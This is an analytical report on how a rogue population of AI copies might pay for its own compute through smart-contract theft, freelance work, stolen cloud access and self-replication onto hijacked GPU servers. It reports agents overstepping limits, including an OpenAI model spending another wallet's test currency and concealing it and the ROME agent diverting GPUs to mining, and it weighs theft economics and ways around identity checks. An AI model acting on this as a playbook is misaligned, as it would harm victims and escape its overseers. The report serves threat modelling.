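GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract and brought in an average of $1,847 per flaw, so to break even it had to find a flaw in at least one of every 1,514 contracts. It found one in about every 1,425. If flaws turn up at random at that rate, roughly 14% of searches this size would find nothing and lose the entire $3,476 spent.

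The margin is sensitive to small changes. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it, but it would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract's token was easier to sell in large amounts. At the June value, the two flaws together would have brought in about $20,000, and a thief could have lost more than 80% of that and still broken even.

Costs were also likely to fall. Xiao and colleagues treat $3,476 as a rough upper bound, because a thief could screen out more of the hopeless contracts before paying to search them. They also calculate that a given compute budget yielded about 3.4 times as many successful exploits as six months earlier. But that figure is based on successful runs, and most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing.

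A population running its own copies would pay for servers instead of API fees, which could cost more or less. The experiment therefore shows that searching for new flaws was close to break-even for models from 2025. It is probably profitable for stronger models, but nobody has published the same calculation for them.

### The agent that spent a stranger's test currency

The agents in these experiments stole because researchers told them to. A case at OpenAI gives some evidence of what an agent may do without such an instruction. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training a research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family on a task that involved updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The model had to put contracts on Sepolia, a network where developers test programs for the Ethereum blockchain. Sepolia charges transaction fees in a test currency with no value outside testing. According to Engadget's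 *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any account it found.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts that the model first tried free services that hand out test currency. When that failed, it looked for accounts whose recovery phrases were public. It checked 362 addresses, found one with enough money and used that account to pay the fees. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning: "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The model then reasoned that the money was effectively abandoned and worthless.

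The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) adds that the model reported finishing the task but did not disclose whose money it had spent. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later, and published its account in October.

The case shows that an agent can notice that it lacks money, look for somebody else's, and spend it, all without being asked. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would take money of real value, because the model gave the currency's worthlessness as one of its reasons.

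It is also weak evidence of skill. The account's key was public, and someone would probably soon take any real money left in such an account. The model also didn't have to convert the currency it took, because it could pay the fee in that currency. OpenAI's slowness to notice suggests a gap in its monitoring, but an owner who loses real money has more reason to raise the alarm.

The model also faced a barrier to entry, because it could write contracts but could not put them on the network until it had some currency. A rogue AI population without currency would face the same barrier on a real network, where nobody gives free currency to everyone who asks.

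### Where the money went in real thefts

Thieves took $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the tracing firm Chainalysis, cited in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Fortune (2025) reported that one theft, from the exchange Bybit in February, accounted for about 40% of the total, and that three thefts accounted for more than two-thirds. Chainalysis attributes at least $2.02 billion of the year's thefts to North Korea.

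The Bybit theft relied on deceiving staff rather than on a flaw in a smart contract. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the attackers got into the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit used. They stole the developer's credentials and eventually took $1.46 billion. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* explains that they tampered with the screen Bybit's staff relied on when approving transfers, so the staff unknowingly approved the theft.

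The number of cryptocurrency thefts rose in the first half of 2026, but the total amount stolen fell. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* counts 207 thefts worth $972 million, compared with 83 worth $2.3 billion a year earlier. It attributes 66% of the money to North Korea, nearly all of it stolen from Drift Protocol and KelpDAO in two thefts in April.

Totals vary with what each firm counts. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) puts the losses at $1.32 billion from 224 incidents, with North Korea responsible for 45%. This total includes a phishing theft of roughly $280 million from a Trezor wallet. TRM Labs leaves phishing out, which may explain most of the gap. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) gives the same totals as TRM Labs but credits them to another firm, Immunefi. The match suggests shared data, so it shouldn't count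 as independent confirmation.

How the thieves got in matters more for a rogue AI population. TRM Labs found that attacks on keys, credentials and the systems that approve transfers made up only about 15% of incidents but 76% of losses. Flaws in smart contracts were behind 125 of the 207 incidents, but together with every other kind of attack they accounted for only the remaining 24% of losses, or $233 million. Sypalo and Syrotin give a much higher figure for contract flaws alone, $529 million. The difference is close to the KelpDAO loss, which the two firms may have classified differently.

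By TRM Labs' figures, theft through contract flaws was worth at most about $470 million a year. At a dollar an hour per copy, that would pay for about 53,000 copies for a year if one population stole and kept all of it. It is only about 2% of the losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre for 2025. The $1.46 billion stolen from Bybit alone would have paid for about 167,000 copies for a year.

SCONE-bench can't show whether AI could carry out a theft like Bybit's, because Xiao and colleagues excluded cases that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people. Other evidence suggests that agents have some of the necessary abilities. The experiments on scams showed that they can be persuasive. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known flaws in ordinary software, such as browsers and operating systems, as intended, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The models had two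 hours for each flaw, and some security protections were switched off. Engadget lists real organisations that AI agents have broken into, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A large theft requires an attacker to combine such abilities against a firm guarding its money, and to go unnoticed until the transfer. North Korea has trained teams for this, along with remote workers it has placed inside cryptocurrency firms under false identities. Its thefts show how much money a capable and patient attacker can take, but they are poor evidence of what a new population of AI copies could earn in its first months.

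### How much thieves keep

Stolen cryptocurrency is easy to move. Within a month of the Bybit theft, the thieves had converted 86% of the stolen ether, Ethereum's currency, into Bitcoin, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. But a rogue AI population would still have to turn its Bitcoin into compute.

Victims recover a small but growing share of what they lose. Sypalo and Syrotin found that 4.6% of the stolen value was recovered in the first half of 2025 and 10.9% a year later. In three cases, the thieves negotiated a bounty of about 10% and returned the rest. In others, network operators blocked the thief. Issuers can also freeze some tokens.

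Losing 10.9% would have turned GPT-5's $218 profit into a loss of about $185. But this average depends on a few large cases, and victims got nothing back in 93% of the incidents. People probably put less effort into recovering $2,000 stolen from an obscure contract than into recovering $200 million, so thieves may well keep a larger share of small thefts.

Tracing also delays thieves. Victims and investigators now make thefts public after about 18 hours on average, down from 37. Thieves then wait about three more days before sending the money to an exchange or to a service that disguises its origin. A population with some savings could easily wait that long, but one living from week to week might have to hurry and take more risks.

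### Whether patching and rescue use up the easy targets

A theft usually empties the contract, so a thief can profit from a flaw only once per contract. A thief can take more by attacking more of the contracts that share the flaw. In one SCONE-bench case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many of the affected contracts.

Other thieves and rescuers are looking for the same flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by one of their two new flaws, an anonymous white-hat hacker recovered all of it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. A rogue AI population that found both flaws but delayed using them might have earned nothing.

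Repair is slower than rescue. Of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, only 153 had a design that lets developers replace the code. The other 72% would keep a flaw for as long as they existed. Developers can also be hard to find. Xiao and colleagues tried to reach two, but got no answer from one and found no way to contact the other. AI can't yet reliably repair the contracts that can be changed. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the original attack in 48% of Huang and colleagues' cases, but only 23% of its patches also left legitimate transactions intact.

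Checking a contract before release is more promising. A developer can have an agent examine one contract for about $1.22, while a thief has to pay for more than 1,400 such examinations to find one flaw. Developers who use the technology therefore have the advantage. Many may not use it, since people can launch a contract anonymously and with little money at stake. Binance Smart Chain alone gained 9.4 million contracts in six months. Only 0.03% of them passed Xiao and colleagues' filters, but new contracts keep arriving.

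Past losses suggest that there are fewer lucrative targets and more small ones. The Block reports Immunefi's finding that losses from DeFi exploits have fallen 74% from their 2022 peak, to $680 million, even as attacks have become more frequent. Chainalysis found that defenders had become better at detecting and even reversing such attacks. TRM Labs attributes the rising number of incidents to the growing number of contracts. Thieves may also be using AI to search contracts that were once not worth a person's time, which would produce the same pattern.

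Patching and rescue therefore seem unlikely to exhaust the supply of flawed contracts, but they may reduce the average amount a thief can take from each one. Competition could also lower thieves' average earnings. If many thieves run similar models over the same new contracts, most will pay for the search but only the fastest will get the money.

Scored for a rogue AI population, flawed contracts and large firms are very different targets:

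| Measure | Flaws in smart contracts | Keys and credentials at large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first dollar | Low: a few thousand dollars of searching and a little currency for fees | High: the thief must break into or deceive a guarded firm |
| Portability | High between cryptocurrencies | High, but large sums attract more tracing |
| Labour need | Almost all model hours | So far, skilled human teams; AI's possible share is unknown |
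| Exposure to interdiction | Rescuers and rivals may get there first; victims recover little afterwards | Low to medium: more organisations join the pursuit |
| Size and depletion of the pool | At most about $470 million a year; new contracts replace emptied ones | Billions in some years, from a handful of thefts |

A thief who exploits flawed contracts searches through a lot of worthless material for an occasional find and doesn't need a victim to cooperate. In that respect, flawed contracts are more like river diamonds than scams are. Large exchanges are more like deep-mined diamonds, which Le Billon rates as only moderately easy for rebels to steal.

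Irregular income would be a problem for a population of AI copies that pays for its servers by the hour. TRM Labs puts the median theft in the first half of 2026 at about $219,000, enough to run 25 copies for a year, but that figure covers only thefts that succeeded. The population would need savings or a steadier income to keep searching for targets between successful thefts.

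## Judging income from freelance and other paid work

Paid work could give a rogue AI population a steadier income than theft. Businesses already buy designs, reports and code from people they never meet, so an AI system could sell such work by posing as a person, or openly as an AI service with no legal owner. Researchers have measured fairly well how much of this work AI can do, but it is much less clear whether an agent without a legal identity could get paid for it.

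### How much freelance work AI can do

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work acceptable.

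The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cites Anthropic's published score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released in November, and gives about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The highest score comes from the company that sells the model, which is a reason for some caution.

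Better models explain only part of the improvement. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent to criticise its drafts. But a rogue AI population could use the same methods, so the later scores are the better guide to what it could do.

The test may understate AI's ability to earn because it leaves out back-end programming and customer service, which may suit AI better than animation does. The test may also overstate that ability. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Real clients change their minds and leave things out of the brief.

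An AI population that had not stolen a leading company's model would have to run an open-weight model or buy access from the company, which could cut it off. None of the 15 systems on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in mid-2026 was an open-weight model, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well a population relying on one would score.

### Whether the accepted projects would cover the costs

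The professionals reported an average price of $633 per project. Multiplying that by the automation rate gives the expected revenue from each attempt:

| Model | Automation rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The actual costs were lower than the limits, which the Center for AI Safety set high enough that most projects would not reach them. These models therefore roughly broke even. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 would bring in $261 per attempt, well over $150.

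The calculation assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This has some support, since success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. But a few large projects, including one that cost more than $10,000, raise the average price, and the median was $200. At the median price, even Fable 5.2 would earn only $83 per attempt.

The $633 figure may also be too high for ordinary freelance work. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork from 89 jobs, or about $260 per job. At that price, Fable 5.2 would bring in about $108 per attempt, which would not cover $150 of spending.

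Cheap models could change the result. At the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues mention, a copy would spend at most $24 on each job, because the test allows 24 hours. If each job paid $260, the copy could break even by succeeding on about one in eleven. No one has shown that a model this cheap can succeed that often.

In all of these figures, the only cost of a failed project is compute. Qu and colleagues include failures and retries as a separate cost in their break-even condition, and this could be the largest cost in freelance work. Fable 5 failed on 84% of projects, and a human freelancer with that failure rate would also face refunds, disputes and bad reviews.

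### Shops that agents ran with real money

A business trial tests buying, pricing and dealing with customers as well as producing something. In a trial Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

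Newer versions of Claude did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. They mostly avoided weekly losses, partly because Anthropic made them check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. That month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a similar trial in its own newsroom. Reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red.

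People did a lot to keep these shops going. Staff from Andon Labs, the company that ran the trials with Anthropic, restocked the shelves. The hosts provided premises, starting money and a building full of customers, and no agent had to open a bank account in its own name. But many customers were colleagues who enjoyed tricking the agent, so the trials may have been harder than ordinary trade in that respect. The trials are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. They do show that an agent can lose money through poor judgement about prices and people even when it can do each task.

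### Accounts, disputes and reputation

An agent needs an account to sell anything on an ordinary freelance platform. Mazeika and colleagues recruited only freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, and a rogue AI population would have to borrow, buy or fake that verification. It would also need an account in somebody's name to receive payment, as in business email compromise, unless the client paid in cryptocurrency.

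Payment also takes time. If a client takes two weeks to approve the work and pay, a copy running around the clock at a dollar an hour costs $336 to run in the meantime, more than the median project is worth. A client who disputes the work may never pay. In one test project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client who opened the model file would have good grounds for a refund.

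A record of satisfied clients makes the next sale easier. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model how well such a record disciplines an agent that can abandon its identity and start again. They score a reputation from 0 to 1 on level, meaning how good the agent's reviews are, and on maturity, meaning how much evidence lies behind them. The amount of work clients offer depends on both, so an agent gets little work if it has excellent reviews from only one client or a long record of bad ones.

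The level moves towards the most recent feedback:

new level = (1 − λ) × old level + λ × latest feedback

λ is the weight that clients put on recent work. Suppose that an accepted project counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0. An agent that satisfies 41.3% of its clients will then drift towards a level of about 0.41, however good its reputation was at the start. Few clients would choose a freelancer who disappoints more than half the time.

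The agent could choose only the kinds of jobs it does well. Early successes in the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The agent could also check its work and deliver only what passed, but AI is not yet good at this kind of checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. Even if the judge had approved every project the humans accepted, nearly two-thirds of the work it approved would have disappointed the client. A judge adjusted for newer models might do better.

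Gatta and colleagues are mainly interested in whether an agent with a good reputation would cheat. Leaving aside deposits and future income, cheating pays more than honest work if

(θ − f) × v > κ

where v is the value that clients entrust to the agent, θ is the share it could take by cheating, f is the share it would earn as an honest fee, and κ is the cost of starting again under a new identity. Suppose that clients entrust $10,000 to an agent that could steal half of it or earn a 10% fee. Cheating would bring in $4,000 more than honest work, so it would pay whenever a new identity cost less than $4,000. The loss of future business could still make honesty the better choice, especially if a reputation takes a long time to rebuild.

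An agent with no lasting identity may intend to deal honestly for years, but it can't easily convince clients of that. A market can require a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. This helps with trust but raises the cost of entry, and a copy that relies on each payment to keep running can't easily afford the deposit.

Platforms can also interrupt income without freezing any of it, by banning mature accounts. The agent can open another account, but it starts again with almost no record. A population of copies could share a few well-established accounts, but each ban would then hurt many copies. It could instead give each copy its own account, but every copy would have to start as a beginner.

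Some markets skip the identity check. ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives an agent a public identity and a record of feedback without linking either to a verified person. Under ERC-8183, which followed in February 2026, a client pays in advance and the money stays locked until an evaluator approves the work. An agent could earn in such a market without a passport or a human accomplice. How much it could earn there is unknown, because Gatta and colleagues' model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much clients spend.

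### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has shown that people with no legal right to a job can earn a lot from remote work. Thousands of its IT workers have taken jobs with foreign companies under false identities. American agencies warned in 2022 that some of them earned more than $300,000 a year, and a United Nations panel of experts estimated in 2024 that together they bring in between $250 million and $600 million a year. If an AI copy cost a dollar an hour to run, that total would keep roughly 29,000 to 68,000 copies running all year, before subtracting any other costs.

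They needed help from people in the countries where they found work. According to American prosecutors, one helper, Christina Chapman, kept dozens of company laptops in her Arizona home so that workers abroad could connect to them and appear to be in the United States. She also received wages in the names of people whose identities had been stolen and sent the money overseas. The scheme involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. It ran for about three years before the FBI searched her home in October 2023, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

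Employers have caught some workers much sooner. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. He had passed four video interviews and a background check with a stolen American identity and a photograph altered by AI. The company noticed nothing wrong with his work or papers, but caught him when his new laptop began loading malware, and cut the laptop off within about half an hour.

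Much of this would carry over to AI. An agent can write code, answer messages and, increasingly, speak on a call. It could also hold several jobs at once and work around the clock. Chapman's role is harder to replace because somebody has to receive the laptop and the wages. But people were willing to do this for a fee, and an agent with some money could pay one too.

As with its thefts, North Korea has advantages that a new AI population would lack. It supports its workers while they look for jobs and has established networks for moving money. But the known cases may understate how well this works, since the most successful workers have presumably not been caught. The evidence suggests that identity checks slow this kind of income and make it depend on helpers, but do not stop it.

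### Whether honest work would escape enforcement

The best argument for expecting a rogue AI population to choose paid work is that such work has no obvious victim. People who lose their savings to a scam complain to the police, and an exchange that loses a billion dollars hires investigators, but a client who gets a good logo at a fair price has no reason to report anything. If the AI copies avoided crime in their daily work, they might attract little attention for years.

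North Korea's experience partly supports this. Many of its workers did the jobs they were paid for, and Chapman's scheme lasted much longer than the Bybit theft could have stayed secret. KnowBe4 noticed its impostor because of the malicious software. An AI worker that only did its job would have avoided that mistake.

Yet the FBI pursued these schemes even when employers were satisfied, because the money went to a government under sanctions and the workers used stolen identities. An AI system that posed as a person would probably break similar laws, even if it did good work. Governments might also come to see paying a rogue AI population as a danger in itself, much as they see paying North Korea.

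Paid work is likely to attract less police attention than fraud or theft. But platforms can ban an account because its owner fails an identity check, even if there is no crime or victim, so the population has to get past a check before it earns anything.

### Falling prices for work that AI can do

Competition may be a bigger problem than enforcement. If an AI system can do a job on its own, the client can usually buy the same service from a lawful company. The Remote Labor Index values each success at the price a human charged, but a client with access to Fable 5.2 has little reason to pay $633 for something the model can make for $150 or less. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect separately as autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when the client uses the cheapest successful method for each, human or AI. As AI becomes able to do more of the work,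 autoflation rises and that work is worth less to a rogue AI population.

The small jobs that a new account could win are already becoming scarcer. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers have acknowledged that AI is affecting contracts worth $500 or less. It also cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, in which postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Entry-level projects fell by a further 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Beginners need those projects to get their first reviews, so building a reputation is becoming harder just as AI is becoming able to do the work.

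The total amount of money is not clearly shrinking, however. Upwork (2026) found that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production had grown by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract had fallen by 13%. Multiplying the two gives:

1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65

Clients therefore spent about 65% more on this work in total, although each contract was worth less. Many people evidently still prefer to pay someone else to use the AI for them.

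The better-paid work is moving towards people who combine AI with expertise. In what Upwork calls AI-augmented professional services, the amount of work grew by 72% and earnings by 22%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Upwork profits from the idea that clients still need freelancers, but its figures are consistent with the Remote Labor Index, in which AI still could not complete most projects. A capable agent might win some of these contracts, but it would compete with human experts who use the same models and can also give a client a name, a work history and someone to hold responsible.

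A rogue AI population would have one advantage over a company. No owner would expect a profit, so it could charge just enough to cover its compute. But it would also have to pay for helpers, replace banned accounts and absorb unpaid work. Lawful access to good models also keeps getting cheaper. For example, Anthropic announced a lower price than for the previous version in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If prices settle close to the cost of compute, a population might cover its running costs from this work but have little left to start new copies.

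Ordinary platforms and markets without identity checks score differently on the five measures:

| Measure | Freelance platforms and remote jobs | Markets without identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first dollar | High without a legal identity: an account, a payee and a first client | Low in documents, but a new agent has no reputation |
| Portability | Medium: wages usually arrive in a named person's account | High: clients pay in cryptocurrency |
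| Labour need | High in model hours, plus some human help with identity and payment | High in model hours, with little human help |
| Exposure to interdiction | Medium: few victims, but platforms can ban accounts | Low for the account; an evaluator can refuse payment |
| Size and depletion of the pool | Very large, with falling prices for simple work | Unknown |

Paid work is more like a legal crop than river diamonds. The grower needs steady labour and a buyer, competes with everyone else who can grow it, and earns a thin margin. Ross found no apparent link between legal farm goods and civil war.

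## Judging stolen computing power

A rogue AI population that got money through scams, theft or paid work would still have to turn it into compute. It could skip that step, and avoid needing a launderer or a bank account, by running on other people's machines without paying for them.

However, nobody can save compute or carry it away. An hour of processor time that a copy doesn't use is lost, and the supply ends when the owner notices and shuts the thief out. A rebel can pocket a river diamond and sell it months later in another country, but stolen compute is more like a mine that rebels can work only until the army returns. It is worse than a mine in that rebels can keep the stones they have already dug out, but better in that a captured mine needs engineers and fuel, while the owner of a hijacked server has already set it up and keeps paying for the electricity.

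### What a copy needs from a machine

Thieves can steal access to a paid AI service, an ordinary computer, or a server powerful enough to run a large open-weight model. The two kinds of machine differ mainly in memory, because a model runs at a useful speed only if it fits in the processors' memory.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the sizes of several open-weight models and the hardware they ran on. The largest has 122 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and its files take up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one gigabyte per billion parameters. It ran on two H100s, specialised graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Models with 27 and 35 billion parameters each ran on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. GLM-5.2, the large model in Anthropic's replication test, would need at least 13 such GPUs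 for its files alone.

Most cloud servers have no GPU. An ordinary machine can often hold a model of about eight billion parameters, which takes up around eight gigabytes at one gigabyte per billion parameters. But the small models in Anthropic's test could not replicate on their own, so one that size may not be able to support itself. Gaming computers fall in between, and Air and colleagues note that their two smaller model sizes should fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

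Using stolen access to a paid AI service takes almost no memory on the thief's side, because the provider runs the model. An agent needs only a small program that sends requests and keeps notes, and it can keep working for as long as the provider accepts its requests. But the model still belongs to the provider, so stolen access doesn't sustain a copy in the sense used here. Only GPU servers can sustain a capable copy that doesn't depend on an AI company.

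### What thieves earn by mining on other people's machines

Criminals have been stealing compute for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. Mining turns compute, which they can't store, into money they can keep, but it earns very little for the amount of compute used.

*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) examines TeamTNT, a criminal group that may have been a single person. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found ten of the group's wallets and linked its activities to about 40 coins of Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency, worth about $8,100 in total. Mining one coin on a rented Amazon server cost roughly $11,000, so Sysdig estimated that the victims lost $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the group gained.

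Sysdig probably missed some wallets, but this should have little effect on the ratio, because each extra coin would add to both the attackers' earnings and the victims' estimated cost. The price of Monero matters more, and the calculation uses prices from around April 2022. The estimate of victims' cost comes from Sysdig's experiments rather than from victims' bills.

TeamTNT allegedly broke into more than 10,000 machines in one campaign. The $8,100 works out to about 81 cents per machine, although the missing wallets would raise that figure. At a dollar an hour, $8,100 would run one copy for about eleven months. Hijacking ordinary machines to mine therefore looks like a very poor way to support a population, even though one person can automate most of it.

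Charles Parks, an American who promoted himself as a cryptocurrency influencer, earned much more for each dollar of computing he stole. Between January and August 2021, he took more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Each dollar he gained cost the companies about $3.50. He probably did better partly because he could choose powerful servers and mine Ether, which was possible until Ethereum stopped paying miners in 2022.

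Parks got computing power without breaking into anything. He opened accounts under various names and companies, talked the providers into giving him more capacity, and deflected their questions about unpaid bills. He told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students. An AI system could tell the same story, but it would first have to pass any identity checks the provider made.

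The case also suggests that a rogue AI population would do better to run copies on stolen compute than to mine cryptocurrency with it. At a dollar an hour per copy, $3.5 million of computing would have run about 600 copies for those eight months, if the servers were suitable. The coins Parks mined would have paid for about 170. He also had to launder the coins through exchanges, an online payment provider and banks. A court later sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes. Mining makes more sense on machines that can't run a useful model, or for building up savings before an owner notices.

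### ROME's mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper by the team that built ROME, describes how the Alibaba-linked agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Most of the paper is about how the team built the agent.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. It found in the agent's logs that the agent had started these actions itself, and the team says that neither the prompts nor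 the tasks called for them.

This is fairly good evidence that the agent's actions produced the traffic, but the cause is much less certain. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, which could mean that the agent sought money to help with its task, or only that training happened to produce a strange habit. The paper reports no experiment that would distinguish between these explanations, such as repeating the training with a different reward, and it doesn't quote the logs or name the task. Live Science suggests that the agent may have been trained on material about mining. Instructions hidden in something the agent read could also have caused the behaviour, a possibility the paper's account of the incident doesn't discuss.

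It isn't entirely clear which model was responsible. The account appears in a part of the paper about preparing training examples, and the team used stronger models, including Claude, to generate some of them. But the account also attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, which came later in ROME's training.

The paper doesn't say how much the agent mined or where any coins went. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent as "attempting" to mine, while the paper says the team observed GPUs being diverted to mining. Neither account shows that the agent ever had money it could spend.

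The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that ROME has 30 billion parameters, so its files would probably fit on one large GPU. But the team had supplied the GPUs, so the case is weak evidence about whether an agent could get one for itself.

### Bills run up on stolen AI accounts

Customers usually connect their software to a paid AI service with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who steals the key can use the service at the owner's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking, and it can cost victims money much faster than illicit mining. Sysdig (2024) reported a victim who lost $30,000 in three hours.

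The bills have since grown. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes incidents that Google and its security business Mandiant investigated in 2026. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 of charges in a day. In the fastest case, a thief made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, costing nearly $1 million.

Small customers are exposed too. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports that three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month with Google received a bill for $82,314. In a post on Google's developer forum, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the owner of an idle prototype describes a theft that lasted about 40 minutes. Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards.

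The longest of these thefts happened to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR's researchers routinely use AI models heavily, so the theft looked much like normal work. An AI developer had supplied the credits for free, and METR had no way to cap spending on them.

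| Victim | Value taken | Time | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of an idle prototype | About $6,000 | About 40 minutes | $9,000 |
| Three developers in Mexico | $82,314 | Two days | $1,700 |
| METR | About $600,000 | Three weeks | $1,200 |
| Company in Google's fastest case | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours | About $125,000 |

These cases probably understate how long small thefts of access can last, because victims notice large bills. The thieves took an average of about $28,600 a day from METR. An agent using $24 a day would take less than a thousandth of that, and a large customer might not notice for months. Thousands of agents would have to either run up conspicuous bills or keep finding new keys.

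A human thief also earns less than the victim is billed. Many thieves supply resellers. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to leading models, so it would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in a million dollars. A rogue AI population could use stolen access itself, without losing value by reselling it. It could also buy access from Jet Night for about $2 a day, but Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys.

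Google expects criminals to favour stolen AI access over illicit mining from now on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. The AI population would then face more rivals for the same keys, which would give companies more reason to set spending limits. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

The provider is the greater threat to an agent that relies on stolen access. The provider can cancel a key in seconds and examine the requests that pass through its servers. If it learned to recognise the agent's requests, it could refuse them whichever key they came with.

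### Copying a model onto a hijacked server

A hijacked GPU server would let a population of AI agents run without relying on AI companies. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested whether AI agents could break into such a server and install a working model there without human help. Earlier tests such as RepliBench scored the necessary skills separately.

The 27-billion-parameter model produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%. The 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9 of 47, or 19%. These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused to take part, as the larger model did in 77 of 124. Refusals would matter less in a population of models inclined to spread, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

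Newer commercial models did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which was nine months older. Neither model had access to its own files, so each installed the 122-billion-parameter open-weight model instead of copying itself. The 81% is therefore better evidence of what open-weight models may soon achieve than of Opus 4.6's ability to spread.

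In one run, the 27-billion-parameter model spread across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes altogether. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene again until they ended the run.

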